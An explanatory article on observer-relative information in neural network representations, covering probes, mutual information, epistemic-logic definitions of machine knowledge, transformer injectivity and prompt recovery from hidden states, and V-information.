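# Observer-relative indistinguishability and usable information in network representations

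## Network states, observers and knowledge as the ability to tell situations apart

Usable information, also called V-information, is the information in a signal that a reader with limited means can extract. The notion applies to any signal, but much of the work on it concerns neural networks, where the signal is a vector (a list of numbers) that the network computes between input and output. Two different vectors are indistinguishable relative to a reader if its decoding methods cannot make use of the difference, even if a better-equipped reader could tell them apart. The subject draws on information theory, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and on epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, which precisely defines what it means for a machine to know a fact. Researchers regularly say that a network knows something that never shows in its output, and whether that is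 true can depend on the reader.

### Reading a hidden state with a probe

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

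$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in material from the vectors of other tokens. The MLP term (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's vector on its own, starting from $h'_\ell$, the sum of the first two terms. The vector that stands at one token after one layer is a hidden state, or representation. So the word "walk" in "they walk" has one state after the first layer, another after the second, and so on up the stack.

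The numbers in a state have no labels. As Barez and colleagues point out, a single number often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so examining the vector entry by entry reveals little. Researchers instead train a second, usually much smaller model, called a probe, to read the state.

Part-of-speech tagging, for example, is the task of giving each word its grammatical category. Spelling alone is not enough to do this, because "walk" is a noun in "the walk" and a verb in "they walk". To find out whether a network's states encode the tag, researchers run the network over sentences that already have correct tags and save the state at each word along with the word's tag. They then fit a function that predicts the tag from the state, keeping the network's weights frozen, and test it on other sentences.

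Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this with ELMo, an older language model, and the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences in which each word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Their simplest probe, trained on 39,832 sentences, computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$. Each of the 45 rows of the matrix $A$ gives a score for one tag by taking a weighted sum of the entries of the state $h$. The vector $b$ shifts the scores, and the softmax turns them into probabilities. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to give the correct tags as much probability as possible. This linear probe tagged 97.2% of the words correctly.

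According to Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a probe's score depends on the probe and the data that trained it, as well as on the network and its training data. He also found that researchers take a good score as a sign of the "quality" of the states, or their "readability", or the "extractability" of the information in them, often without defining these words. A bad score is even harder to interpret. Some researchers concluded from one that the property was absent from the state, others that it was present but not in a useful form. Barez and colleagues note that the probe may also be too simple to detect the property.

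### What an ideal reader could learn

The mutual information between states and tags depends only on how they occur together, and not on any probe. Belinkov describes training a probe as one way to estimate it.

The definition starts from entropy. If a variable $Z$ takes each value $z$ with probability $p(z)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

The entropy of $Z$ is the smallest average number of yes-or-no distinctions needed to specify $Z$. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes it as the uncertainty of an ideal observer who knows the true probabilities. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has none.

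Conditional entropy, $H(Z|R)$, is the entropy that remains in $Z$, on average, once the observer has seen another variable $R$. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

$$I(Z;R) = H(Z) - H(Z|R)$$

In *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, Witten (2018) explains conditional entropy and mutual information using a noisy message from Alice to Bob. Conditional entropy is the information about Alice's message that Bob still lacks after receiving the noisy version, and mutual information is the information he has gained.

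Suppose a text contains "walk" eight times, and that some layer puts the word in one of only two states, A and B.

| | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 3 | 1 |
| State B | 1 | 3 |

Nouns and verbs are equally common, so the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty before looking at the state. In state A the tag is a noun with probability 3/4, which leaves $-\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34 - \tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14 \approx 0.81$ bits. In state B the probabilities are reversed, which leaves the same amount. The conditional entropy is therefore about 0.81 bits and the mutual information about 0.19 bits. An observer who always guesses the likelier tag is now right six times out of eight instead of four, although most of the original uncertainty remains.

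### Knowledge as ruling out the alternatives

Mutual information comes in degrees, but knowledge is all-or-nothing under the definition most often used in epistemic logic. In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed that an agent knows a fact when the fact holds in every possible world consistent with the agent's information.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives a simple example. Zoe cannot see her yard, which may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, so there are four possible worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks, so Zoe can tell the two worlds with a hen from the two without, but she can make no further distinctions. Suppose there is a hen and no dog. The worlds she cannot rule out are "hen and dog" and "hen, no dog". She knows there is a hen because both of these worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog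 because only one of them does.

Zoe's four worlds fall into two cells that do not overlap, so the cells form a partition. This happens whenever indistinguishability is an equivalence relation, meaning that every world is indistinguishable from itself, that if A is indistinguishable from B then B is indistinguishable from A, and that if A is indistinguishable from B and B from C, then A is indistinguishable from C. An agent knows whatever is true in every world in its cell.

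Computer scientists applied this definition to machines in the 1980s. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) treats knowledge as a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment. The usual view at the time was instead that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from the sentences it stores. *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) argues that knowledge in Rosenschein's sense can obey the standard logic of knowledge even when the machine stores no sentences. The definition therefore suits neural networks, whose layers hold vectors.

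Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, define what a component of a system knows. The system's global state consists of the state of the environment and a local state for each component. A component knows a fact if the fact is true in every global state in which the component has its current local state.

The set of runs determines which states "every global state" covers. A run is one complete history of the system, and the system is the set of all runs that could happen. In the poker example from *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications*, the runs could be all the possible deals and sequences of bids. What an agent knows depends on which runs are in the set. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, describes a run in which Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and he receives it at time 2. If messages in this system can get lost,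 Alice does not know at time 2 that Bob has it, because in another run that looks the same to her, it never arrived. If the same run belongs to a system where delivery always takes exactly one step, she does know, even though nothing about her is different.

The analyst also has to choose what goes into the local state. *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems* notes that the framework makes no assumptions about this. As a rule of thumb, Moses suggests including the local information that the agent may use when deciding what to do. Halpern and Moses describe the extremes in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*. A processor whose local state is its complete history makes the finest possible distinctions and never forgets. One whose local state is the same in all circumstances knows everything that is true throughout the system and nothing else. If the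 local state is only the current contents of memory, the processor can forget, since two different pasts may lead to the same memory.

### One layer's vector as the local state

With frozen weights and no randomness, a network computes the same vectors every time it gets the same input. A run is then one pass of one input through the layers, and the set of runs is the set of inputs under consideration. The layer number does duty for time. For the local state, take the vector at one layer and one token. (This is a slightly stingy choice, since the later layers of a transformer can also use the vectors at other tokens.)

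Here are four inputs and three made-up layers, each of which gives the second word a state of two numbers.

| Input | Tag of second word | Merging layer | Near-equal layer | Scrambling layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the walk | noun | (1, 0) | (1, 1.000001) | (0, 0) |
| the run | noun | (1, 0) | (2, 1.000001) | (1, 1) |
| they walk | verb | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| they run | verb | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |

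In the merging layer the two nouns share a state, and so do the two verbs. The partition has one cell for each tag, so in all four cases the network at this layer knows whether the second word is a noun, but not whether it is "walk" or "run". Zoe is in the same position. Suppose we add a fifth input, "the old", and the layer also gives it (1, 0) because it registers only whether the first word was "the". The cell for (1, 0) then contains an adjective, so the network no longer knows that "walk" in "the walk" is a noun, although only the set of runs has changed, as in Alice's case.

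Go back to the original four. The near-equal and scrambling layers give every input a vector of its own, so each cell holds a single input and the network knows everything there is to know about it, the tag included. Mutual information agrees. If the inputs are equally likely, the tag has 1 bit of entropy, and all three layers carry the whole bit. The agreement is no accident: leaving aside situations of zero probability, an agent in state $r$ knows the value of $Z$ exactly when $H(Z|R=r)$ is zero. (In the example with eight walks, neither state gives knowledge of the tag, although both give some information about it.)

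Recovering the tag requires different abilities in each layer, though. In the near-equal layer, the tag depends on the sixth decimal place of the second number, so an observer who rounds to three places can recover the word but not the tag. In the scrambling layer, the differences are large, but the nouns sit at two opposite corners of a square and the verbs at the other two. No straight line separates the nouns from the verbs, so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four correctly. A probe that can check whether the two numbers are equal classifies all four correctly.

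The possible-worlds rule takes none of this into account. Under the rule, any difference between two vectors, however small or scrambled, counts as one that the network can tell. Its developers acknowledge this. Halpern and Moses say that the rule ascribes knowledge independently of a processor's computing power, and that a definition that accounts for computing power is often crucial when knowledge is supposed to match what the processor can do. Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external, meaning that a designer uses it to reason about the system, but a component cannot use it to answer questions. Moses is willing to say that the switch of a bed lamp, when off, knows that the lamp is not lit.

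There is still a decent case for keeping the rule. Moses proves that if a fact is a necessary condition for an action, and the agent's local state determines whether it acts, then the agent must know the fact whenever it acts. Otherwise the agent would also act in some situation with the same local state where the fact was false. The same reasoning applies to a network whose later layers receive only the vector in question. If the network outputs "noun" only for nouns, then no input that gets this output can share its vector with a verb. The rule therefore sets a hard limit on what any later computation could achieve, though the actual computation may fall well short of it.

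### How an observer can fall short

Saying that a network can tell two situations apart leaves open whose ability to distinguish them should count. The possible-worlds rule and mutual information both assume an observer who can use any difference, but real observers have limited computation, data and access.

In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern and Pucella (2005) say that the possible-worlds approach suits only "ideal knowers". Their work on security considers an eavesdropper who cannot factor the large numbers on which the RSA cipher relies. Only one message fits both the encrypted text and the public key, so under the possible-worlds rule the eavesdropper knows the message, even though in practice they cannot read it. Algorithmic knowledge, the alternative Halpern and Pucella build on, credits an agent only with what its own procedure computes. A linear probe on the scrambling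 layer is limited in a similar but milder way.

Data limits what an observer can decode, separately from computing power. A probe learns its decoding rule from labelled examples, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that larger probes need more of them. An observer may therefore be able to run the right decoder but have too few examples to find it. Hewitt and Liang note that, given a lossless encoding of the input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

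Observers also differ in what they can access. Barez and colleagues distinguish behavioural methods, which use only inputs and outputs, from mechanistic ones, which also use the network's activations and weights. Someone who has a file of saved states but no weights falls between the two, because they cannot run the network on candidate inputs to check whether any of them produces a given state, as an observer with the weights can.

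The network's own later layers are also an observer, though an unusual one, because they perform a fixed computation and get no labelled examples beyond what training has built into them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) proposes that a system's state represents a feature only if the state carries mutual information about the feature and the system itself can exploit that information. On this account, the scrambling layer represents the tag only if a later part of the network can, in effect, compare the two numbers.

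## Why an observer without limits finds the same information in every layer

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a linear probe on each layer of deep image networks. The deeper the layer, the better a linear probe could separate the classes of image. A basic theorem of information theory shows that this improvement does not come from the network adding information about the class.

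### Processing cannot add information

The theorem is the data-processing inequality. For any property $Z$, any variable $R$ and any function $f$,

$$I(Z;R) \ge I(Z;f(R))$$

An observer who holds $R$ can always compute $f(R)$ and then do whatever someone holding only $f(R)$ would do, so holding $f(R)$ alone can't be an advantage.

The merging layer in the earlier example gave both nouns the state (1, 0) and both verbs the state (0, 1). If the next layer adds the two numbers, all four inputs get the state 1. This erases the bit of information about the tag, and no later layer that works from this state can restore it. If the next layer swaps the two numbers instead, it loses nothing, because a second swap undoes the first.

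Now write $X$ for the input and $R_\ell$ for all the vectors after layer $\ell$, taken together. Each layer works only from the one before it, so

$$I(Z;X) \ge I(Z;R_1) \ge I(Z;R_2) \ge \dots \ge I(Z;R_L)$$

The vectors in a layer, taken together, gain no information with depth, but the vector at a single token can gain information through attention. Before the first layer, the vector for "walk" reflects only the word and perhaps its position. Afterwards, it can also reflect whether "the" or "they" came before. An ideal observer that sees the whole layer can therefore do no better with a later layer than with an earlier one, so the improvement that Alain and Bengio found must come from the class becoming easier for a linear probe to extract.

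### If no two sentences share an embedding

The deeper layers of a language model may not lose any information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues this for BERT, a transformer in which each word's vector, or embedding, can draw on the words on both sides of it.

Let $S$ be the sentence. BERT computes the embeddings from the sentence and nothing else, so by the data-processing inequality they carry at most as much information about $Z$ as $S$ does. Now assume that BERT never produces the same embedding twice, whether for two different sentences or for two positions in one sentence. The embeddings then identify the sentence, which means that there is an inverse function, $\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}$, that turns them back into it. Applying the inverse is itself a kind of processing, so the inequality holds a second time:

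$$I(Z;S) \ge I(Z;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(Z;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(Z;S)$$

The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so the quantity in the middle must equal it. The embeddings therefore carry exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does.

The argument doesn't depend on what $Z$ is or how good BERT is. It holds for every map that gives different sentences different representations, including one that assigns each sentence an arbitrary serial number. Pimentel and colleagues accept the consequence that a perfect probe would measure how far sentences determine tags, which is a property of the language rather than of BERT. If probing means estimating mutual information, they write, then looking for syntax in embeddings is "nonsensical".

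The argument's weak point was its assumption that BERT never gives two different sentences the same embedding, which in 2020 was plausible but unproven. Pimentel and colleagues defend it by noting that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so if BERT drew its embeddings at random from a bell curve, the chance of a repeat would be zero. But BERT computes its embeddings rather than drawing them at random, and some of its operations merge different vectors or come close to it. The normalisation step, for example, almost erases the difference between a vector and twice that vector.

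### The case for the strongest probe

Many researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one might learn the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the state. Pimentel and colleagues instead conclude that one should always use the probe that performs best, however complex it is.

The argument starts from the usual measure of a probe's errors, cross-entropy. If the probe gives the correct tag a probability of $q$, its loss on that word is $-\log_2 q$ bits, and the cross-entropy $H_q(Z|R)$ is the average loss. Let $p(z|r)$ be the true probability of tag $z$ in state $r$, and $q(z|r)$ the probe's. For each word,

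$$-\log_2 q(z|r) = -\log_2 p(z|r) + \log_2\frac{p(z|r)}{q(z|r)}$$

Averaged over all words, the first term on the right becomes the conditional entropy. The second becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones:

$$H_q(Z|R) = H(Z|R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The divergence is zero if the probe's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy therefore never falls below conditional entropy, and

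$$I(Z;R) \ge H(Z) - H_q(Z|R)$$

Researchers can measure the right-hand side. Apart from sampling error, it never exceeds the mutual information, so the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the closest estimate.

In the earlier text, "walk" occurs eight times, and the likelier tag is correct three times out of four in each state. The mutual information was about 0.19 bits. Four probes would give different estimates of it, depending on the probability each assigns to the likelier tag.

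| Probability given to likelier tag | Cross-entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Estimated information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 1.67 | 0.86 | −0.67 |

The last three probes all pick the right tag six times out of eight, but the two mistakes add much more to the cross-entropy of the overconfident ones. "Best" in this argument means lowest cross-entropy, not highest accuracy.

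Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the state encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, and given their definition they are right. A probe can only learn to predict tags from states if the states carry information about the tags, and the mutual information counts all of it, however hard the probe had to work. The price is that the estimate, if it is any good, comes out the same for every injective layer. (In practice it may not be good: in their own measurements on BERT, even the best of 50 trained probes sometimes fell short of what the inequality guarantees.)

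### A proof for decoder-only models

Five years later, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of transformer, the decoder-only model, which is the usual design for text generators. In these models, a token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. They proved that, with probability one, different prompts give the last token different vectors in the final layer.

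The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many prompts. It also assumes that the starting weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and that training uses a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that includes common activation functions such as GELU but excludes ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

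For two different prompts, let $h(\theta)$ be the squared distance between their final vectors when the network has weights $\theta$. The network's components are real-analytic, so $h$ is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. One setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that pass that token's embedding through to the end. If the prompts differ only earlier, an attention head that attends almost entirely to the first difference separates them. So the weights that give the two prompts the same final vector have volume zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that do this for at least one pair also have volume zero. Weights drawn at random from a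 continuous distribution therefore give every prompt a different final vector with probability one.

The argument for an untrained network also holds after any finite number of training steps, because the weights still have a continuous distribution. Each gradient step is a real-analytic map of the weights. It can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but except on a set of volume zero, it cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. Training therefore has zero probability of steering the weights into the bad set.

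Someone can still create collisions deliberately by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding, so that prompts differing only in those tokens share all their states. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, also points out that the guarantee for training does not cover some common practices, such as clipping gradients and updating weights in low precision, so the theorem strictly covers an idealised version of how companies train their models.

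If two prompts have different final vectors, their vectors must also differ somewhere in every earlier layer, because the final vector is a function of all the vectors at any earlier layer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from the final vector to the model's probabilities for the next token.

None of this holds for neural networks in general. Many image networks use ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, and squeeze their data through narrow layers. Spiridonov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a layer's own input a linear decoder could reconstruct from its output. In seven of the nine image networks they tested, the share fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than a single pixel. (Part of the drop may reflect the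 limits of the decoder, as they acknowledge.)

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other text, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than $10^{-6}$ apart, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. The tests covered a tiny fraction of possible prompts, but they provide evidence about ordinary trained models, whose training the theorem may not cover.

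### Rebuilding the prompt

An inverse can exist without anyone being able to compute it. For decoder-only models, Nikolaou and colleagues give a method, SIPIT, that computes the inverse quickly from the network's weights and the vectors at every position of one layer.

The first token's vector depends on that token alone. The observer runs the network on one candidate token after another until the result matches the observed vector. Once the first token is known, the second vector depends only on the second token, so the observer finds that token the same way and continues through the rest of the prompt. A prompt of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal V|$ takes at most $T|\mathcal V|$ trials. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000, so a ten-token prompt takes at most 320,000 trials, although there are about $10^{45}$ possible prompts.

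SIPIT also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, describe a slower method that also recovers the prompt one position at a time, using the final-layer states of GPT-2 Small. At each position, they adjust an artificial embedding by gradient descent until it nearly reproduces the observed state. They then look up the nearest real tokens and test them. With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidates per token, they recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. Doubling the adjustments and allowing 10,000 candidates raised this to 97.5%. Most of the errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings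 lie close together. The states had not lost the information, since a wider search fixed most of these errors and SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in a comparison of the two methods.

They also found that an observer can check whether the recovered text is correct without seeing the original. Running the recovered tokens through the network again reproduces the observed states almost perfectly if every token is right. If any of them is wrong, the mismatch accumulated by the end of the prompt is about ten orders of magnitude larger.

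Both methods need the states at all positions. The last token's state alone identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the prompt from it efficiently. With only that state, the step-by-step search cannot check its guesses until it has guessed the entire prompt.

### What rounding changes

The proofs assume that a vector's entries are real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers store each entry in about 16 bits. This difference matters, although Pimentel and colleagues set it aside in a footnote.

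A single vector has limited capacity. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, calculate that a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers holds 32,768 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 can take about 17 bits to specify, so the vector has room for at most 1,931 arbitrary tokens. Beyond that length there are more possible prompts than vectors, so some prompts must share a last-token state. A whole layer does not have this limit, because it has one vector for every token and its capacity grows with the prompt.

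Collisions can also come much sooner. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared sequences with copies that repeat the last token once more. They proved that the two final states get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow longer, if the influence of position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the gap was near the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, because the gap never reaches zero in exact arithmetic. But the clear separation that Nikolaou and colleagues found in ordinary text does not extend to every kind of prompt. An observer who holds the whole layer could still tell the two sequences apart, because the longer one has one more vector.

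Rounding to multiples of $\delta$ moves each number by at most $\delta/2$, and a vector of $d$ numbers by at most $\delta\sqrt d/2$. Two vectors more than $\delta\sqrt d$ apart therefore cannot round to the same vector. Using this condition, von Strauss compared last-token states from Llama and Qwen models at different precisions. He found no collisions at the models' normal 16 bits or after rounding the states to 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

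Rounding the weights, by contrast, produces a slightly different network that still computes finely graded states. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, and SIPIT recovered every prompt from two such models.

Noise, like rounding, can make a prompt unrecoverable from the network's states. SIPIT tolerates errors of up to half the distance between the states of competing tokens, but larger errors can make it fail. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained an inverter that recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly from clean states, but none from states with suitable noise added. The noise also makes the states less useful to the network itself. Bell tried 1,536 kinds of noise on single-layer states, and none both kept the model's predictions moderately intact and gave moderate protection against an attacker who picks the prompt from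 a list of candidates.

So there is good evidence that real models are generally injective, with known exceptions for very long or repetitive prompts, coarse rounding and added noise. Most of the length-related exceptions affect the last token's state, not the layer as a whole.

### Knowing everything the prompt determines

Suppose that no two prompts share a state at some layer, as in the near-equal and scrambling layers. Under the possible-worlds rule, the network then knows every fact that the prompt determines. If the prompt contains the product of two 300-digit primes, the network knows both primes after the first layer, even if its weights are random, since the theorem covers untrained networks. It does not know facts that the prompt leaves open, such as tomorrow's weather.

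A claim like "the model knows the answer by layer 20" is then true but empty, because it is just as true of layer 1. Mutual information fares no better, as it is the same at every layer. What injectivity does settle is one of the questions that Belinkov found researchers answering differently, namely what a bad probe score means. If a probe of the last token's state fails, Nikolaou and colleagues conclude, the reason is not that the information is missing. (For earlier tokens it may well be missing, if the property depends on words that come later.)

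Counting only what an observer can work out efficiently does not separate the layers. Efficiently here means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the prompt's length. This limit does exclude the primes, as long as factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe. But if an efficient program can compute a property from the prompt, an observer who holds the weights and one layer's states can rebuild the prompt with SIPIT and then run the program. Both stages are efficient, so the observer can compute the property efficiently from layer 1 as well as from layer 20.

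A later layer offers this observer nothing more, even though the network has done useful work by then. The observer can rebuild the prompt from layer 1 and run the network forward, so it can compute anything the network computes on the way to layer 20. Requiring the observer to be efficient makes some facts easy to obtain and others hard, but the same facts are easy at every layer.

The argument holds only for an observer with the weights, all the positions and enough precision. Layers can differ a great deal for weaker observers, such as a linear probe trained on a few thousand labelled states. Pimentel and colleagues grant that BERT may make syntax easier to extract than it is in the raw sentence, and urge researchers to define "ease of extraction" rigorously. They knew of only one possible attempt at such a definition, a paper from the same year by Yilun Xu and colleagues, which introduced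 V-information.

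## Usable information for a limited observer

A linear probe can gain from a later layer even where an ideal observer gains nothing. To measure that gain, a definition of information has to specify which decoders the observer may use. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) keep Shannon's formula, which subtracts the uncertainty after seeing the state from the uncertainty before, but replace the ideal observer in both terms with the best decoder from a set V that the analyst fixes in advance.

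### The definition

A decoder $f$ takes a state $r$ and gives each value $z$ of the property a probability, $f[r](z)$. It must also give probabilities when it receives no state, an input that Xu and colleagues write as $\varnothing$. A set V of decoders is a predictive family if it satisfies a condition they call optional ignorance. Whenever a decoder in V outputs some probability distribution, V must also contain a decoder that outputs the same distribution for every state and for $\varnothing$, so that the observer can always ignore the state.

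The linear probe $\mathrm{softmax}(Ar+b)$ satisfies the condition. If every entry of $A$ is zero, the output depends only on $b$, which can be chosen to produce any distribution that gives every tag a positive probability.

The V-entropy of $Z$ is the lowest average loss that decoders in V can achieve without the state:

$$H_V(Z) = \inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Z)\right]$$

The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss they can achieve with it:

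$$H_V(Z|R) = \inf_{f\in V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](Z)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the true distribution of states and labels. The infimum, $\inf$, is the lowest value that the decoders reach or get arbitrarily close to. The two formulas involve separate searches, so the best decoder without the state need not be the best one with it. V-information is the difference:

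$$I_V(R\to Z) = H_V(Z) - H_V(Z|R)$$

Xu and colleagues show that V-information can give misleading results without optional ignorance. Suppose a linear probe lacks the term $b$ and receives a vector of zeros when there is no state. It can then only give two tags equal probability, for a loss of 1 bit. Suppose also that 90% of words are nouns and the rest verbs, and that one entry of every state is always 1. When given a state, the probe can use that entry in place of $b$, learn that nouns are common and cut its loss to 0.47 bits. It would appear to extract 0.53 bits from an entry that never changes. V-information can also be negative if the decoders in a family cannot disregard an irrelevant state.

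For linear probes with $b$, and for neural networks that end in a softmax with a free $b$, the V-entropy equals the ordinary entropy $H(Z)$, because $b$ can match the true frequency of each tag. V-information is then $H(Z)$ minus the lowest cross-entropy in V. This difference is Pimentel and colleagues' lower bound on mutual information. They treat the gap between this bound and the mutual information as an error to reduce with a better probe, but under Xu and colleagues' definition, the gap is information that this observer cannot use.

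If V contains every possible decoder, the best one outputs the true probabilities, so V-information equals mutual information.

The other choice applies when the property is a number, such as a word's position in its sentence. Each decoder predicts a bell curve of fixed width, centred on a weighted sum of the state's entries plus a constant. If the curve's variance is 1/2, the loss, with natural logarithms, is the squared error plus a constant. Without the state, the best centre is the mean of $Z$, and the average squared error is the variance of $Z$. With the state, the best decoder is found by linear regression, so V-information is the variance that the regression explains. If the variance of $Z$ is 4 and the regression leaves an average squared error of 1, V-information is 3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the regression has explained three quarters of the variance. Unlike mutual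 information, V-information here depends on the units of $Z$, because the curve's width stays the same when the units change.

### Four states and a product

Suppose a layer has four equally likely states, each a pair of numbers that are either 1 or −1. The label is the sign of their product, "+" or "−". This is the scrambling layer from the noun and verb example, with −1 in place of 0, so the mutual information is again 1 bit.

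Now let V be the set of log-linear decoders, another name for the linear probes above. With two labels, the softmax depends only on the difference between their scores, which has the form $s = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + b$. The decoder gives "+" the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and "−" the remaining probability. Let the margin $m$ be $s$ when the true label is "+" and $-s$ when it is "−". The margin is positive when the decoder gives the true label the higher probability. The loss is then $\log_2(1+e^{-m})$.

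| State | Label | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | $w_1 + w_2 + b$ |
| (−1, −1) | + | $-w_1 - w_2 + b$ |
| (1, −1) | − | $-w_1 + w_2 - b$ |
| (−1, 1) | − | $w_1 - w_2 - b$ |

The four margins add up to zero whatever the weights are, so their average is zero. The loss is a convex function of the margin (its graph curves upwards), so the average loss is at least the loss at the average margin, which is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Because the curve has no straight stretches, the average loss equals 1 bit only if all four margins are the same. They must then all be zero, which requires $w_1 = w_2 = b = 0$. The best log-linear decoder therefore gives each label a probability of one half in every state. The V-entropy and the conditional V-entropy are both 1 bit, so V-information is 0.

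A linear probe can classify three of the four states correctly, an accuracy of 75%, even though the usable information is zero. For example, the weights $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and bias $b = -1$ give the right label a probability of 73% in three states, at a loss of 0.45 bits each, but only 5% in the state (−1, −1), at a loss of 4.40 bits. The average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than ignoring the state.

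Suppose the next layer computes

$$r' = \max(0,\, r_1+r_2) + \max(0,\, -r_1-r_2) - 1$$

which takes two ReLU units. The result is 1 if the two numbers are equal and −1 otherwise, so it is their product. A decoder with the score $wr'$ has a margin of $w$ in every state. At $w = 5$ its loss is about 0.01 bits, and the loss approaches zero as $w$ grows. No log-linear decoder reaches zero exactly, which is why the definition uses an infimum. The conditional V-entropy is now 0, and V-information has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

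The ideal observer, on the other hand, has lost something. The new layer gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1) the same state, so in the noun and verb example nobody can tell "the walk" from "the run" any more. The entropy of the state has dropped from 2 bits to 1, while the usable information about the tag has gone up. (A transformer layer adds to its input, so it could write the product into a third entry and leave the first two alone.)

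### How computation creates usable information

Xu and colleagues use decryption as an example. Halpern and Pucella's eavesdropper knew an RSA message in principle but could not read it. The encrypted and decrypted texts have the same mutual information with, for example, the message's topic. But if V is a set of ordinary language-processing functions, the encrypted text has almost no V-information about the topic, while the decrypted text may have a lot.

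Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. The inequality still holds, because it is a theorem about mutual information, but V-information does not obey it. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) say more cautiously in *Data Checklist* that processing adds no new information but can make existing information more usable. For softmax probes, V-information never exceeds the mutual information, which processing cannot raise, so a layer can at most make existing information usable.

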